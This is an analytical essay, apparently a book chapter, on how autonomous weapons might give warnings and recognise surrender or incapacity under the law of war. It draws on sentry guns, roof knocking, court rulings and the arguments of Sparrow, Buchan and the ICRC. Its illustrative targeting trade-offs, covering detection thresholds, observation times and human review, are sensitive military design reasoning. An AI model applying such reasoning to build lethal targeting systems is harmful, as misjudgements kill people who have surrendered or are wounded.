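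Accounts of the SGR-A1 sentry robot differ on whether the robot or a human operator speaks to an intruder. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, writes that the robot can issue verbal warnings, recognise surrender motions such as raised hands, and fire a light machine gun at people up to 800 metres away who do not surrender. In SIPRI's account, the robot only alerts an operator, who takes control, speaks to the intruder through the gun's audio equipment and decides whether to shoot. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* describes a voice-recognition challenge in which the intruder has to give an access code.

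They also disagree about whether the gun can fire without a human decision. Samsung denied it in 2007 and again in 2010, when a spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Velez-Green cites many news reports and experts who say it can, along with a 2007 remark by the head of Samsung's team that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could decide, but one word is weak evidence, especially in an interview with a foreign magazine. The news reports may also have copied one another. However, Samsung had good reason to deny an autonomous mode whether or not one existed, and Velez-Green concedes that the question remains open.

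The Super aEgis II is better documented. SIPRI reports that DODAAM originally designed it to carry out every step autonomously and gave it a speech interface to question and warn people. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added safeguards and now offers three modes. In the strictest, an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. In the loosest, nobody supervises it. DODAAM says that all its current users have chosen the strictest mode, but they can change this setting. New Atlas' *DoDAMM's Super aEgis 2* describes the autonomous mode as "firing first and asking questions later", which is probably a joke but, taken literally, would mean that the gun shoots before it warns.

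Sources disagree about whether these guns were deployed in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip between North and South Korea. Brehm places the Super aEgis II there, as does StrategyPage (2020), which reports that one in a concrete tower failed to fire when ordered to during an exchange of machine-gun fire in May 2020. SIPRI states that neither South Korean model was ever fielded in the zone, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. The armistice is weak evidence, since both sides had machine guns there in 2020. South Korea may also have installed the Super aEgis II after 2017, when SIPRI was writing.

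None of these accounts describes an intruder hearing or obeying a challenge. They show that engineers can build a gun that issues spoken warnings, but not whether anyone would understand those warnings at 400 metres in the rain.

The accounts reveal a flaw in the SGR-A1's design. Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any human in the zone as an enemy, which Velez-Green defends by arguing that the DMZ has no civilians. That is nearly true, but Brehm notes that a few North Korean defectors have crossed, and once a South Korean civilian. None of them would know an access code, and failing to give one shows only that a person is not on the guard's side. It would be more useful to tell a defector to stand still and wait for a soldier.

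### What roof knocking suggests

"Roof knocking" is a controversial form of warning in which an aircraft drops a small or non-explosive munition on the roof of a building to tell the people inside that a real bomb will follow within minutes. Israeli forces used it in Gaza in 2008–09 and again in 2014, often along with telephone calls. Israel presents it as a precaution that goes beyond what most armies do, and points to buildings that emptied before the bomb fell.

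The UN inquiry into the first of those wars rejected the method, concluding that a missile on the roof is not an effective warning and amounts to an attack on the civilians beneath it. The UN inquiry into the 2014 war found that some families did not realise the small explosion was a warning, and that others had too little time to get out. A family that has just felt something hit the roof may reasonably think that the attack is over, or that the street is more dangerous than the stairwell. In terms of the five conditions, people clearly perceived the signal but often did not understand it.

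American forces copied the technique in Mosul in 2016, against a house where the Islamic State group was said to keep cash. They exploded a missile above the roof, and a woman and children who lived there came out. An American general, Peter Gersten, later told reporters that the woman ran back inside after the crew had released the bomb, and that she died. She had been seen obeying the warning, but the procedure failed to protect her in the last seconds, after the final reassessment.

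It is hard to say how often roof knocking saves lives. Investigators mostly see the cases that went wrong, armies prefer to publicise their successes, and nobody knows how many people would have been at home without the warning. The practice does show that warnings can empty a building, but a fixed delay is not enough to ensure that everyone has left, and human crews watching live video have still misjudged whether they had.

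A machine following the same procedure would have all of these problems. It would need to keep checking the building after the warning instead of attacking after a fixed delay. It would also need to be able to break off very late, which favours a weapon that can steer away after release. A drone that can hover for twenty minutes has time to warn people by loudspeaker, which would be better than using the small munition.

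### People who stay

Civilians who stay behind after a warning are still civilians, whether they are stubborn, ill or looking after someone else. An army may be tempted to treat them as enemies, or as having accepted the risk, but the law does not allow this. The attacker must still count them when judging whether the expected harm would be excessive. The same applies to patients who remain in a misused hospital after the time limit has passed.

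Courts have set firm limits on lethal force after an ignored warning in policing and border control. Brehm reviews European Court of Human Rights judgments on shootings in the UN-monitored buffer zone in Cyprus. They indicate that the authorities must assess in each case whether lethal force is absolutely necessary, even if the person has ignored a warning, seems to be carrying a weapon or is wearing an enemy uniform. The end of a warning period is therefore not a lawful reason to kill someone outside active fighting.

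Signs and fences have not been enough either. In a Turkish case, soldiers had laid mines around their post, fenced the area, put up signs and warned the nearby village. A boy followed his sheep in and lost a leg. The court found the measures "clearly insufficient" to keep out civilians, including children, especially since the mines were on the village's grazing land. Brehm notes that the court also relied on a treaty that did not exist at the time, which weakens the judgment somewhat. The former head of East Germany's border troops also argued that its border mines stood behind high fences and clear warning signs. In a related case, the court held that the mines and the orders to the border guards flagrantly infringed human rights.

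Software should never classify a person as hostile because they failed to respond to a warning. A failure to respond can justify the next step, such as a second message, a light, a barrier or a call to a guard, but only something else the person does can justify lethal force.

Some people cannot respond to a warning, including deaf people, small children, people who do not understand the language and anyone too frightened to think. Adding lights to a spoken warning reaches some of them, and recording it in the local languages reaches others. No signal reaches everybody, so a weapon that relies on warnings alone will sooner or later shoot someone who never knew about the warning.

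### Surprise and exposure

Soldiers object to warnings on practical grounds, because a warning alerts the enemy to the coming attack and reveals the weapon's position.

Losing surprise matters a great deal in an assault, which is partly why the words "unless circumstances do not permit" exist. It matters much less when guarding a border or an airbase, where the purpose is to keep people out and an intruder who turns back after a warning achieves that. Velez-Green's main argument for the SGR-A1 is that it deters North Korea from attacking, and a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it.

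An enemy can exploit a predictable warning sequence. Scouts could approach the line repeatedly, note where the spoken warning starts and how long the gun waits, and map its blind spots at no risk. In an assault, forty attackers could use the waiting time to spread out. Designers can vary the timing a little. More usefully, they can end the sequence when somebody opens fire, because shooting already shows the hostile intent that the challenge was meant to test for. Velez-Green gives the case of a sniper, where a split second may decide whether the attack continues, and nobody argues that a sniper must be warned first.

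The objection that a warning exposes whoever gives it is the weaker one for a machine. A sentry who shouts reveals his position and may be killed, whereas a gun turret risks only damage. Engineers can also put the loudspeaker a hundred metres from the gun, and a loudspeaker is cheap to replace. Brehm observes that removing human guards from danger also removes a key justification for deadly force. The same reasoning narrows the exceptions in Principle 10, since an officer's own safety is one of the main reasons for skipping a warning. A machine can wait longer than a frightened young soldier with a rifle, which may be the best argument for letting a machine handle the challenge. That argument holds only while the intruder could not hurt anyone behind the machine.

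### When the weapon leaves no room for a warning

The ICRC rejects the excuse that circumstances did not permit a warning when an army has chosen a weapon that cannot give one. It takes the same position on weapons too fast for anyone to stop. If another feasible weapon would allow an effective warning, the law may require the commander to use it.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a fuel depot where twenty civilians work the night shift. The commander could send a swarm of autonomous drones that will search the district and, at some point in the next three hours, strike any fuel tank they find. Or the commander could send a piloted drone, whose crew can telephone the depot, watch the workers leave and then strike. If the depot and its fuel will still be there in half an hour, surprise adds nothing, and the commander should use the piloted drone.

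The answer changes if a telephone warning would lead air defences around the depot to shoot down the piloted drone. The circumstances then rule out a warning with either weapon, and the ICRC's argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other, although the duty to limit civilian harm may still give one. The ICRC says only that the rules "may" require switching weapons, so a commander in a hurry could easily decide that they don't.

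Brehm similarly argues that a state using sentry weapons cannot excuse a missing warning by pointing out that no human was there to give it, if the state itself chose to have no one there. This seems right, and it puts some pressure on designers as well as commanders to provide for warnings. A loudspeaker, a light and a timer cost little compared with the rest of a sentry gun, so the maker of one that lacks them has trouble arguing that a warning was not feasible. On a small munition that dives at its target within seconds, this equipment would be useless, so any warning has to come from people before they launch it.

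## Recognising surrender and incapacity

When a weapon broadcasts an order to stop, some enemy soldiers will surrender. Others surrender in the middle of a fight, without being warned first, to whoever is attacking them. No attacker may lawfully strike a person who has clearly surrendered. An army that uses an autonomous weapon against people therefore needs either a weapon that can recognise surrender or good reason to think that nobody the weapon strikes will have surrendered.

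### What counts as surrender

The treaties protect soldiers who surrender but barely explain how to do it. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, drew on military manuals and other state practice to propose a three-stage test for war on land:

1. The person does something that clearly shows they no longer intend to take part in the fighting.
2. A reasonable combatant in the attacker's position would have noticed and understood it.
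3. The person submits unconditionally to the other side's authority.

Running away does not by itself count as surrender. American forces kept attacking Iraqi troops who were retreating at the end of the 1991 Gulf War, and the Department of Defense told Congress that a retreating force remains dangerous because it can turn and fight. In the same war, American forces used tanks fitted with ploughs to fill in Iraqi trenches, burying soldiers who had tried to surrender. The Department replied that a surrender is effective only if the attacker can receive it and act on it, which is hard in the middle of an assault. Buchan accepts this but adds that attackers must make a reasonable effort to look. A commander who has night-vision goggles and time to use them should check before opening fire. Designers should probably apply the same reasoning to surrender when choosing a drone's camera.

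The usual signs depend on who is surrendering. Buchan and Sparrow between them describe these:

| Who surrenders | Usual signs |
|---|---|
| Soldiers on foot | Lay down weapons and raise hands |
| Tank crew | Turn the turret backwards, open the hatches, and stand on or beside the tank |
| Warship | Lower the flag, or signal with flags and lights |
| Submarine | Call by underwater telephone, or surface and fly a white flag with the crew on deck or in boats |
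| Aircraft | Waggle the wings with the cockpit open |

According to the official commentary on Additional Protocol I, a soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising his arms while still carrying a weapon. Software that requires him to drop the weapon first would fail to recognise his surrender.

States also disagree about what a white flag means. In the manuals Buchan surveyed, Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire treat it as a sign of a wish to negotiate, not necessarily to surrender. The British manual defines it only as a wish to communicate, but notes that in practice it has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or small parties show it. Confusion about the flag can be deadly, as it was at Goose Green in the Falklands war of 1982. Some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag,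 and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. Argentine fire killed all three, possibly from soldiers who did not know about the flag.

A programmer can avoid most of the dispute over whether a white flag means surrender or a request to negotiate, because the law also protects people who cross the lines to negotiate. Holding fire on whoever carries the flag is therefore safe under either reading. Neither reading settles whether the weapon may fire on the forty men in the trench behind him.

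People on the ground can surrender to an aircraft if they do it clearly enough, according to Buchan and the scholar Adam Roberts. Both reject the advice a military lawyer gave during the Iraq war, after the crew of an American Apache helicopter radioed that two insurgents had got out of their truck wanting to surrender. The lawyer said that nobody can surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed the insurgents. If the lawyer had been right, armed drones would never need to recognise surrender.

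### Sparrow's argument

In 2015 Sparrow gave what he believed was the first in-depth treatment of the ethics of surrender to autonomous weapons. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers must not attack people who have clearly surrendered.
2. To spare them, a weapon has to perceive what people are doing, which is harder than perceiving what objects are there.
3. The signs of surrender vary between countries and between types of unit.
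4. Recognising surrender is therefore a matter of recognising an intention.
5. Enemies can fake surrender, so the weapon must also distinguish real intentions from pretended ones.
6. Machines will find this difficult for "perhaps the next several decades".
7. Using them where people may surrender is therefore ethically doubtful, unless someone else can do the recognising.

Sparrow was fairly optimistic about recognising objects. He suggested that a weapon might identify an enemy soldier as any body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This profile also illustrates his second premise, because a man who drops his rifle at his feet and puts up his hands still matches it.

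The fourth premise concerns what surrender is. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and intends the enemy to notice. Sparrow adds that they intend to make their intention to stop so plain that it would be unreasonable for the enemy to miss it. He compares surrender to acts that people perform by declaring them. A person who signals a genuine intention to stop fighting surrenders by giving that signal.

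Faking surrender in order to attack is perfidy. Sparrow worries that troops would put up their hands whenever the weapon came near and pick up their rifles again once it had gone. He grants that a weapon could recognise the trick if the same troops opened fire straight after it broke off its attack. If they then put up their hands a second time, the weapon would have the harder task of judging whether they meant it.

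### Does the weapon have to read minds?

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* disputes the fourth premise. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the person surrendering must make that intention clear, and the attacker has no duty to infer unexpressed intentions. The recognised gestures also tend to disarm whoever makes them, since someone who has put down their rifle and raised their hands cannot shoot. Wood argues that machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and that some weapons already do.

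This is a convincing reading of the law. It also weakens the fifth premise, because a weapon can respond to a faked surrender without detecting the lie. It holds fire while the man's hands are up, and he loses his protection as soon as he reaches for the rifle. If he raises his hands again, the weapon can hold fire again. Commanders would dislike that, but the enemy gains less from the trick if the weapon keeps tracking him, and video of the trick could later help convict those who used it.

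The claim about existing weapons is weaker. Wood cites South Korean sentry guns, but reports in the endnote only that people claim the guns can recognise several signs of surrender. The accounts of these guns conflict, and none gives an error rate.

The ICRC replies that a sign of surrender a human would recognise may not be recognisable from sensor data. A soldier laying down his weapon to raise his hands and a soldier about to shoulder his weapon and attack may make similar movements, at least as software represents them. It adds that only humans can reliably judge the context of such gestures.

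The problem in this example is worst for a weapon that decides from a single image. After another second or two, the movements look different, because the rifle ends up either on the ground or at the man's shoulder. If the weapon waits, the army may lose only a cheap drone, or the people the drone is protecting may be killed. How long the weapon observes before it strikes is therefore an important setting, which designers can fix in advance.

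The claim that only humans can judge context is harder to assess. Winter (2020) argued in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* that machines may already observe and recognise things better than people do, but that their judgement was much more limited. He concluded that using autonomous weapons with the technology of the time would be unlawful. The distinction between recognition and judgement is useful, although AI has improved most in judgement since 2020. But software that can reason about an unusual scene is large and slow. Even the small language models that Li and colleagues ran on a laptop were too slow for this, since a man bending down with a rifle will finish the movement within a second or two.

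### The wounded who make no sign

Wood's reply does not help with people who cannot express anything, such as the unconscious and the badly wounded, whom the law also protects. The ICRC notes that wounded people may lie still, gesture incoherently because of unbearable pain, or move towards the enemy line to get medical care. A man staggering towards the enemy in search of a medic may match a target profile meant for attackers.

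Incapacity is harder to recognise than surrender. On a thermal camera, an unconscious soldier, a sleeping one and a sniper lying in wait all appear as warm shapes on the ground. The law allows an attack on the sleeping soldier and the sniper, but not on the unconscious one. A body cools after death, but a soldier who is bleeding and unconscious can stay warm for a long time. In 2019 the British group Article 36 doubted that anyone can adequately encode "hors de combat", since it is a fluid category that people apply by judging each situation.

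*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* applies the Rendulic rule, named after a case tried following the Second World War, to excuse attackers who could not reasonably have known that someone was wounded. A fast-jet pilot who strafes a position repeatedly, for example, can hardly tell whether the first pass left wounded men there. Even the First Geneva Convention's duty to search for the wounded does not require an army to search at every moment of a battle.

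Unlike a jet, a small drone can hover ten metres above a man and observe him for a minute. If the Rendulic rule excuses the pilot for lack of information, it should set a higher standard for people who send a machine that can collect that information.

Designers can protect some of the wounded without recognising them. Wood suggests using a weapon for single strikes, so that it cannot kill people its first strike wounded. A drone with several munitions could similarly avoid striking the same spot twice, or attack only people who are upright and holding a weapon. Enemy soldiers would soon learn to lie down, which would save some of them but also stop their advance. These rules would still not protect a man who was wounded by someone else an hour earlier and is now trying to stand, using his rifle as a crutch.

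Some research addresses finding casualties from the air. *ATRACT* (2026) concerns a robotic system to support casualty triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In a scenario in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a drone reports wounded soldiers to an operator through an AI assistant. Such systems can help medics even if they are often wrong, because a false report leads to a wasted journey. The most serious error for a weapon is failing to detect that a person is wounded, and a system accurate enough for medics may be far too likely to make that error.

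### What drones can recognise now

It is no longer true, as Sparrow wrote in 2015, that even the most sophisticated vision systems cannot reliably recognise objects in real time, from a moving machine, across a range of surroundings and in natural light. In *FlyPose*, Farooq, Brenner and Stütz (2026) equipped a quadcopter with software that finds people in the video and estimates the positions of their limbs, which is most of what a machine needs to detect raised hands. The software takes about 20 milliseconds per image on a small onboard computer.

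On UAV-Human, a set of drone footage, their software's score for locating joints rose by 16.3 points on a scale of 100. Its score for finding people rose by an average of 6.8 points on four other datasets. Both scores combine how much the software finds with how often it is right. The 16-point gain is large, but it was possible only because earlier scores were so low. The team lists low resolution, steep viewing angles and limbs hidden behind the body as the main obstacles. For example, footage from directly overhead shows only the head, shoulders and perhaps the fists of a man with his hands up.

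Some of the better-looking results in this field come from weak tests. Varga (2026) re-examined a published evaluation of Liu and Szirányi's gesture recognition system, which was meant to let people signal to rescue drones, and showed that it did not measure how well the system worked on people outside its training data. According to *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), the dataset consisted of six participants performing a set of gestures. Testing on people who also appear in the training data partly measures whether the software has learned how those six people gesture, but a weapon would have to recognise surrender by enemy soldiers who are not in that data.

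UAV-Human is better in this respect. According to *Heatmap Pooling Network for Action Recognition from RGB Videos* (2025), the dataset shows 119 people performing 155 actions in 45 settings, by day and night, and developers train on 89 of the people and test on the other 30. Other collections are much smaller. *Beyond the Horizon* (2025) uses one with 240 clips of 13 common outdoor actions. *FR-GESTURE* (2026), which describes a dataset of hand signals from emergency workers to robots, still lists scarce data among the field's unsolved problems.

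A detector can also perform much worse in flight than in testing. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) describes a small indoor drone that obeys gestures only from a person whose face it has verified. At the same threshold, the face check wrongly rejected people 23 times as often on the drone's own video as in offline tests, because of problems such as compression, motion blur and lighting. The same increase would raise the share of surrenders a detector missed from 1% in the laboratory to 23% in the air, but the factor for surrender will differ because recognising faces requires finer detail than recognising raised arms.

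Nearly all of this research concerns people who are cooperating and unhurt. Published error rates for frightened soldiers dropping rifles, or for anyone in smoke or fog, are hard to find. Armies may have such figures but keep them secret.

Drones can probably already recognise a standing man raising his hands in daylight with useful accuracy, so Sparrow's forecast of "several decades" looks too long for that part of the problem. The public evidence does not show that machines are close to handling smoke, odd angles, unfamiliar signs or the silent wounded, but AI is now progressing fast enough that a forecast in decades would be rash.

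### How good is good enough?

Sparrow describes three standards that a machine might have to meet:

- **The average soldier.** The machine does as well as real soldiers do in the field, including the careless and the vengeful ones.
- **The reasonable soldier.** It does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered.
- **Near perfection.** It almost never attacks anyone who has surrendered.

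People who judge rules of war by their results should accept the average soldier as the standard, because a machine that does better will save lives. Those who think each surrendered soldier has a right to protection should require at least the standard of a reasonable soldier, because using a robot doesn't reduce what an army owes its prisoners. Sparrow thinks a case can also be made for requiring near perfection, since there is no obvious upper limit on how well a machine can see and human limits need not set the standard. He does not choose among the three.

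The law comes closest to using a reasonable soldier as its standard, which is also the second stage of Buchan's test. But what is reasonable depends on the danger, so it seems fair to expect a drone to wait longer than a soldier who may die while waiting.

All three standards are hard to test. Nobody has good figures for how often soldiers miss a surrender, because the witnesses are usually dead or have reasons to lie, so testers can't put a number on "as good as the average soldier". Near perfection is easier to define, but proving it takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a machine misses no more than one surrender in 1,000, testers would need it to recognise about 3,000 in a row. They would also have to stage these surrenders with actors, who may behave differently from people afraid of being shot.

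### Missed surrenders and false signals

A detector can miss a real surrender or report one that did not happen, and reducing one of these errors usually makes the other more common.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people match a weapon's target profile during a campaign and 50 of them are surrendering. A surrender detector recognises 95% of real surrenders and wrongly reports a surrender for 10% of the other people.

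- Of the 50 people surrendering, it recognises 47.5 and misses 2.5.
- Of the 950 still fighting, it wrongly reports 95 as surrendering.
- It therefore makes 142.5 reports of surrender, and only a third of them are real.

Even with a 95% detection rate, the weapon attacks two or three people who have surrendered, and two out of three of its surrender reports are false. Because fighters outnumber surrendering soldiers by 19 to 1, even a small error rate among the fighters produces more reports than the real surrenders do.

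The commander can adjust the threshold, meaning how sure the software must be before it reports a surrender. The table shows what might happen.

| Threshold | Real surrenders recognised | Fighters wrongly reported | Surrendering people attacked | Fighters wrongly spared | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 30% | 0.5 | 285 | 15% |
| Middle | 95% | 10% | 2.5 | 95 | 33% |
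| High | 80% | 2% | 10 | 19 | 68% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle saves 7.5 surrendering people and lets 76 more fighters go, or about 10 fighters for each life saved. Lowering it again, from middle to low, saves only two more people and lets another 190 fighters go, or 95 for each life. This harms the army using the weapon, since some of those fighters will go on to kill its soldiers. A high threshold harms enemy soldiers who followed the legal rules for surrender. It also harms their side and may eventually harm the attacker, because troops who see that surrender fails have a reason to fight to the end.

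The results also depend on how the war is going. If the enemy army is collapsing and 500 of the 1,000 people are surrendering, the same detector at the middle threshold misses 25 of them, ten times as many as before. But 90% of its reports of surrender are now correct, a much higher share than before. A winning army might therefore lower the threshold at the same time as its weapon's reports start to look most trustworthy.

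The 10% rate applies only to fighters who are not trying to fool the detector. If 100 of the 950 learn to raise their hands whenever a drone appears, the detector will report about 95 of them as surrendering, along with 85 of the rest. Only about a fifth of its reports will then be real surrenders.

More observation can make the detector more accurate without changing its threshold. At 20 milliseconds per image, ten seconds of video gives 500 images, but if they are all blurred and show the same man from the same angle, the detector will mostly repeat the same mistake. A drone would probably gain more by flying round to view him from the side.

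### Asking a person

One remedy is to have a human confirm each strike, but this requires a radio link and would be slow and tedious in the example. At the middle threshold, the weapon flags 857.5 people for attack, of whom 2.5 are surrendering. A person who checked every image would find about one surrender in 343. At 30 seconds per image, the work would take about seven hours.

A person who checks only the reports of surrender has less to review but never sees the 2.5 people the weapon missed, as Sparrow pointed out. It is better to set the threshold for reporting a surrender low and have a person review the resulting 334.5 reports. The weapon then misses only 0.5 surrenders on its own, and the person can clear it to attack the fighters it wrongly spared. If the link is down, the weapon holds fire on everyone it has reported.

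How well human operators would recognise surrender or incapacity is uncertain. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that there is "as yet no evidence" that labels drawn over the video by vision software reduce errors or improve ethical decisions, although armies assume they will. The label "combatant" could just as easily lead a tired operator not to look for raised hands.

### Surrender beacons

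Sparrow also considers giving military units a radio beacon that sends an agreed surrender signal on an agreed frequency. A machine can read such a signal far more easily than a gesture, even in fog. Fitting beacons to ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles seems practical, but giving one to every infantryman in the world is less so. Sparrow thinks it wildly implausible that militias and insurgents could afford them.

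Surrender beacons raise a more serious problem for people who don't have one. If raised hands still count as surrender, the weapon must be able to recognise them even with beacons in use. If only the beacon counts, a soldier whose beacon is lost or broken cannot surrender to the machine. Sparrow finds it contestable whether such a rule is acceptable, because no policy can guarantee that every surrender succeeds, and human attackers miss signals too. But missing a man's raised hands is different from deciding beforehand to ignore them. Article 36 warns that adapting the battlefield to the limits of autonomous weapons may shift the burden, so that people have to prove they are not targets when the attacker should have to establish that they are. A beacon-only rule would shift the burden in this way, because soldiers would need a working beacon to show that they had surrendered.

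Beacons are still worth having as an extra sign of surrender on vehicles and ships. They would be easy to fake, but so is a white flag. Jamming by either side might also block the signal, so a weapon should not treat a missing signal as evidence that nobody is surrendering.

### Targets whose surrender is easy to see

Sparrow thinks the most promising solution he considers is to use autonomous weapons only where the signs of surrender are clear or surrender rarely occurs. A tank with its turret reversed and its crew standing on top looks quite different from one that is fighting. Machines can also read flags and lights on ships fairly well.

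The weapon still has to look for these signs. The imaginary drone with File A had "tank" on its list and would have bombed a surrendered tank, because a tank with its turret turned round still looks like a tank. Its developers would have to prohibit attacks on tanks with open hatches and people on top, and accept that some crews who have not surrendered and are only getting some air will escape.

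Sparrow's treatment of aircraft is less satisfying. He says the problem effectively does not arise in air combat because there is no widely agreed way for an aircraft to surrender, although the official commentary on Additional Protocol I describes waggling the wings with the cockpit open. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* observes that pilots now often fight at distances where nobody could see this signal, and that they can call on an open radio channel. A weapon that does not monitor the radio cannot detect such a call. Surrender in the air is certainly rare, but that is a different reason for setting the problem aside from the one Sparrow gives.

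### Tight and long leashes

When a weapon cannot recognise surrender, the person launching it may be able to check for surrender first. Sparrow calls a weapon "on a tight leash" if it strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few targets that someone is already watching. In his example, a submarine captain checks that an enemy ship has not surrendered, then fires a torpedo. The ship surrenders while the torpedo is running, and the torpedo sinks it. Sparrow calls this a tragedy but not a war crime, and people do not generally think torpedoes should be able to recognise surrender.

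A weapon is on a long leash if it travels or waits for a long time, or perhaps if it has wide freedom to choose its targets. Sparrow imagines an unmanned submarine that hunts all military shipping in a large area. When it finds a ship, nobody will have checked whether the crew has surrendered.

The torpedo is a slightly odd example of a tight leash, since some heavy torpedoes can run for forty minutes at maximum range. The example is persuasive because a human has looked at the particular ship being attacked, and ships rarely surrender in the time the torpedo takes to arrive. Infantry can surrender in two seconds, so forty minutes would be a very long time to leave a weapon running against them.

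Suppose that one ship's crew in 1,000 surrenders in any given hour, and that surrendered crews remain in the area for five hours before someone takes them away. If a captain checks a ship and immediately fires a torpedo that takes forty minutes to reach it, the chance of hitting a crew that has surrendered is about 1 in 1,500. For an unmanned submarine that has been hunting for days and cannot recognise surrender, the chance is about 1 in 200 for each ship it attacks. If it attacks 20 ships, the chance that at least one crew had surrendered is nearly 10%. Hunting for a month instead of a week does not change the risk per ship, because surrendered crews leave the area, but it gives the submarine time to attack more ships.

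Sparrow gives two reasons to doubt that a low enough risk of attacking people who have surrendered makes an autonomous weapon acceptable, even though it does for other weapons. First, an army may owe reasonable precautions to each person it is about to kill, and an estimate made before launch that few targets will have surrendered may not satisfy that duty. Second, letting a weapon operate with little supervision may come close to denial of quarter, the forbidden practice of fighting so that there are no survivors, if the commander knows that the weapon will ignore attempts to surrender. This depends on whether the rule requires armies to protect the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to deny it deliberately.

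The two sides of the wider debate are closer than usual on denial of quarter. The ICRC says that using autonomous weapons against people may break the rule against denying quarter if the weapons cannot recognise surrender or incapacity, particularly when they are used in swarms or otherwise on a large scale. Wood accepts that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would break the rule. Wood also accepts that autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless their users deploy them in a way that makes this ability unnecessary.

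Sparrow remains "conflicted" about the long leash. He notes that if launching the weapon counts as attacking everything it might strike, the chance of attacking someone who has surrendered grows with the number of possible targets, however good the detector is. The person launching it could avoid this conclusion by saying that the machine makes its own attacks, but then it is unclear who is responsible for them. The ICRC's position rules out that argument, because it holds that a human makes every attack and must judge all the possible strikes before activation. A commander who accepts this position and has a weapon that cannot recognise surrender is left with the tight leash, which against soldiers on foot means watching them until launch and striking within seconds.

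## Demanding and accepting surrender

An army can demand that enemy soldiers surrender before they offer to. A surrender demand is a signal telling them to stop fighting and submit, with force to follow if they do not. It works only if they lay down their weapons and stay, whereas people can obey a warning by leaving. If a loudspeaker orders a patrol away from a fence and the patrol walks home, the warning has worked, even though the same soldiers may return the next day with mortars.

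A demand can also make surrender easier to recognise, because whoever writes the message can specify the sign, such as dropping the rifle, raising both hands and walking towards a flashing light. The software then has one known sequence to look for. A project summary published by NCN, Poland's science funding agency, treats how people should surrender to a robot as an open question and suggests that settling it might improve surrender generally, which today is "a tense and ambiguous affair". But DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, points out that the law does not prescribe any particular signal. A weapon programmed to demand raised hands must therefore also spare anyone who clearly surrenders in another way.

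### No general duty to ask

Attackers usually have no duty under IHL to invite surrender before they strike. According to Buchan, this is true even when the enemy is hopelessly outgunned, because people who want to surrender have to make that clear themselves.

The exception is someone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress and lands in enemy territory. The enemy must give that person a reasonable opportunity to surrender, unless he is plainly engaging in a hostile act. This rule does not protect paratroopers. A drone set to attack anyone carrying a gun could easily break the rule, since downed pilots often carry pistols.

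Human rights law may add a wider duty in civil wars. In 1982 the UN's Human Rights Committee found against Colombia because its police had killed a group of suspects without warning them or giving them any chance to surrender. Buchan reports that later rulings conflict on whether this standard applies when a state fights an armed group. A growing number of scholars think it does wherever the government controls the area well enough to make arrests. On that view, a government using drones against rebels in a province it controls would have to make every reasonable effort to offer surrender first, but it would not have to do so in a war against another state's army.

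Medieval custom allowed besiegers to sack a city they had stormed after it refused to surrender. Under modern law, a soldier who has ignored earlier demands can still surrender, and Article 40 of Additional Protocol I forbids even threatening the enemy that there will be no survivors. A message recorded for a drone's loudspeaker can therefore lawfully be "Surrender or we will attack", but not "Surrender by noon or nobody will be spared".

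### The argument from the expendable machine

There is a moral argument that an army using machines should do more than the law requires:

1. Soldiers may attack without asking first largely because waiting could cost them their lives.
2. A machine has no life to lose, so it can afford to wait.
3. Waiting can save lives, because some of the people it would have killed will surrender.
4. So, where the military cost is small, the machine should demand surrender before it attacks.

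The third premise is the most secure. Sparrow notes that surrender also saves the lives of soldiers on the winning side who would have died if the fighting had continued.

The first premise is only partly true. An artillery crew ten miles away is in no danger from the infantry it shells, yet it has no duty to demand their surrender. Armies also attack without demanding surrender because they want surprise, and because the people they attack may otherwise kill someone else. The argument therefore does not show that existing law contains a special duty for machines, though it might persuade a commander to put one in the rules of engagement.

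Whether the second premise holds depends on the machine. A large armed drone such as the American Reaper costs tens of millions of dollars, and no air force regards it as expendable. A small attack drone may cost a few hundred dollars and usually destroys itself when it strikes. An army that lets a small drone wait mainly risks losing the chance to strike.

Suppose an army sends out 100 small drones, and each finds one enemy soldier. If the drones demand surrender before attacking, some soldiers comply, but the rest have time to take cover or shoot.

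| | Attack without asking | Demand surrender first |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers who surrender | 0 | 20 |
| Soldiers the drones hit | 70 | 40 |
| Soldiers still fighting | 30 | 40 |

The demand spares 30 people from being hit but leaves 10 more soldiers fighting. The army would need about 117 drones to put 70 soldiers out of action if it demanded surrender first. About 23 soldiers would surrender, so the drones would hit 47 instead of 70. The 17 extra drones would cost $8,500 at $500 each. If 40 in every 100 soldiers surrendered, the army would need no extra drones.

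Some harms do not appear in such a table. The soldiers still fighting may kill people before more drones arrive. A mortar crew shelling a village can fire ten or more rounds during a one-minute demand, so nobody should have to demand that crew's surrender before striking. Fighters might also use the minute to run into an occupied house, where a strike would endanger the residents.

Demanding surrender by loudspeaker from a quadcopter circling overhead sacrifices little surprise against the soldiers below, since they can usually hear the drone already. But their comrades in the next trench will also hear the loudspeaker, and losing surprise against them matters more.

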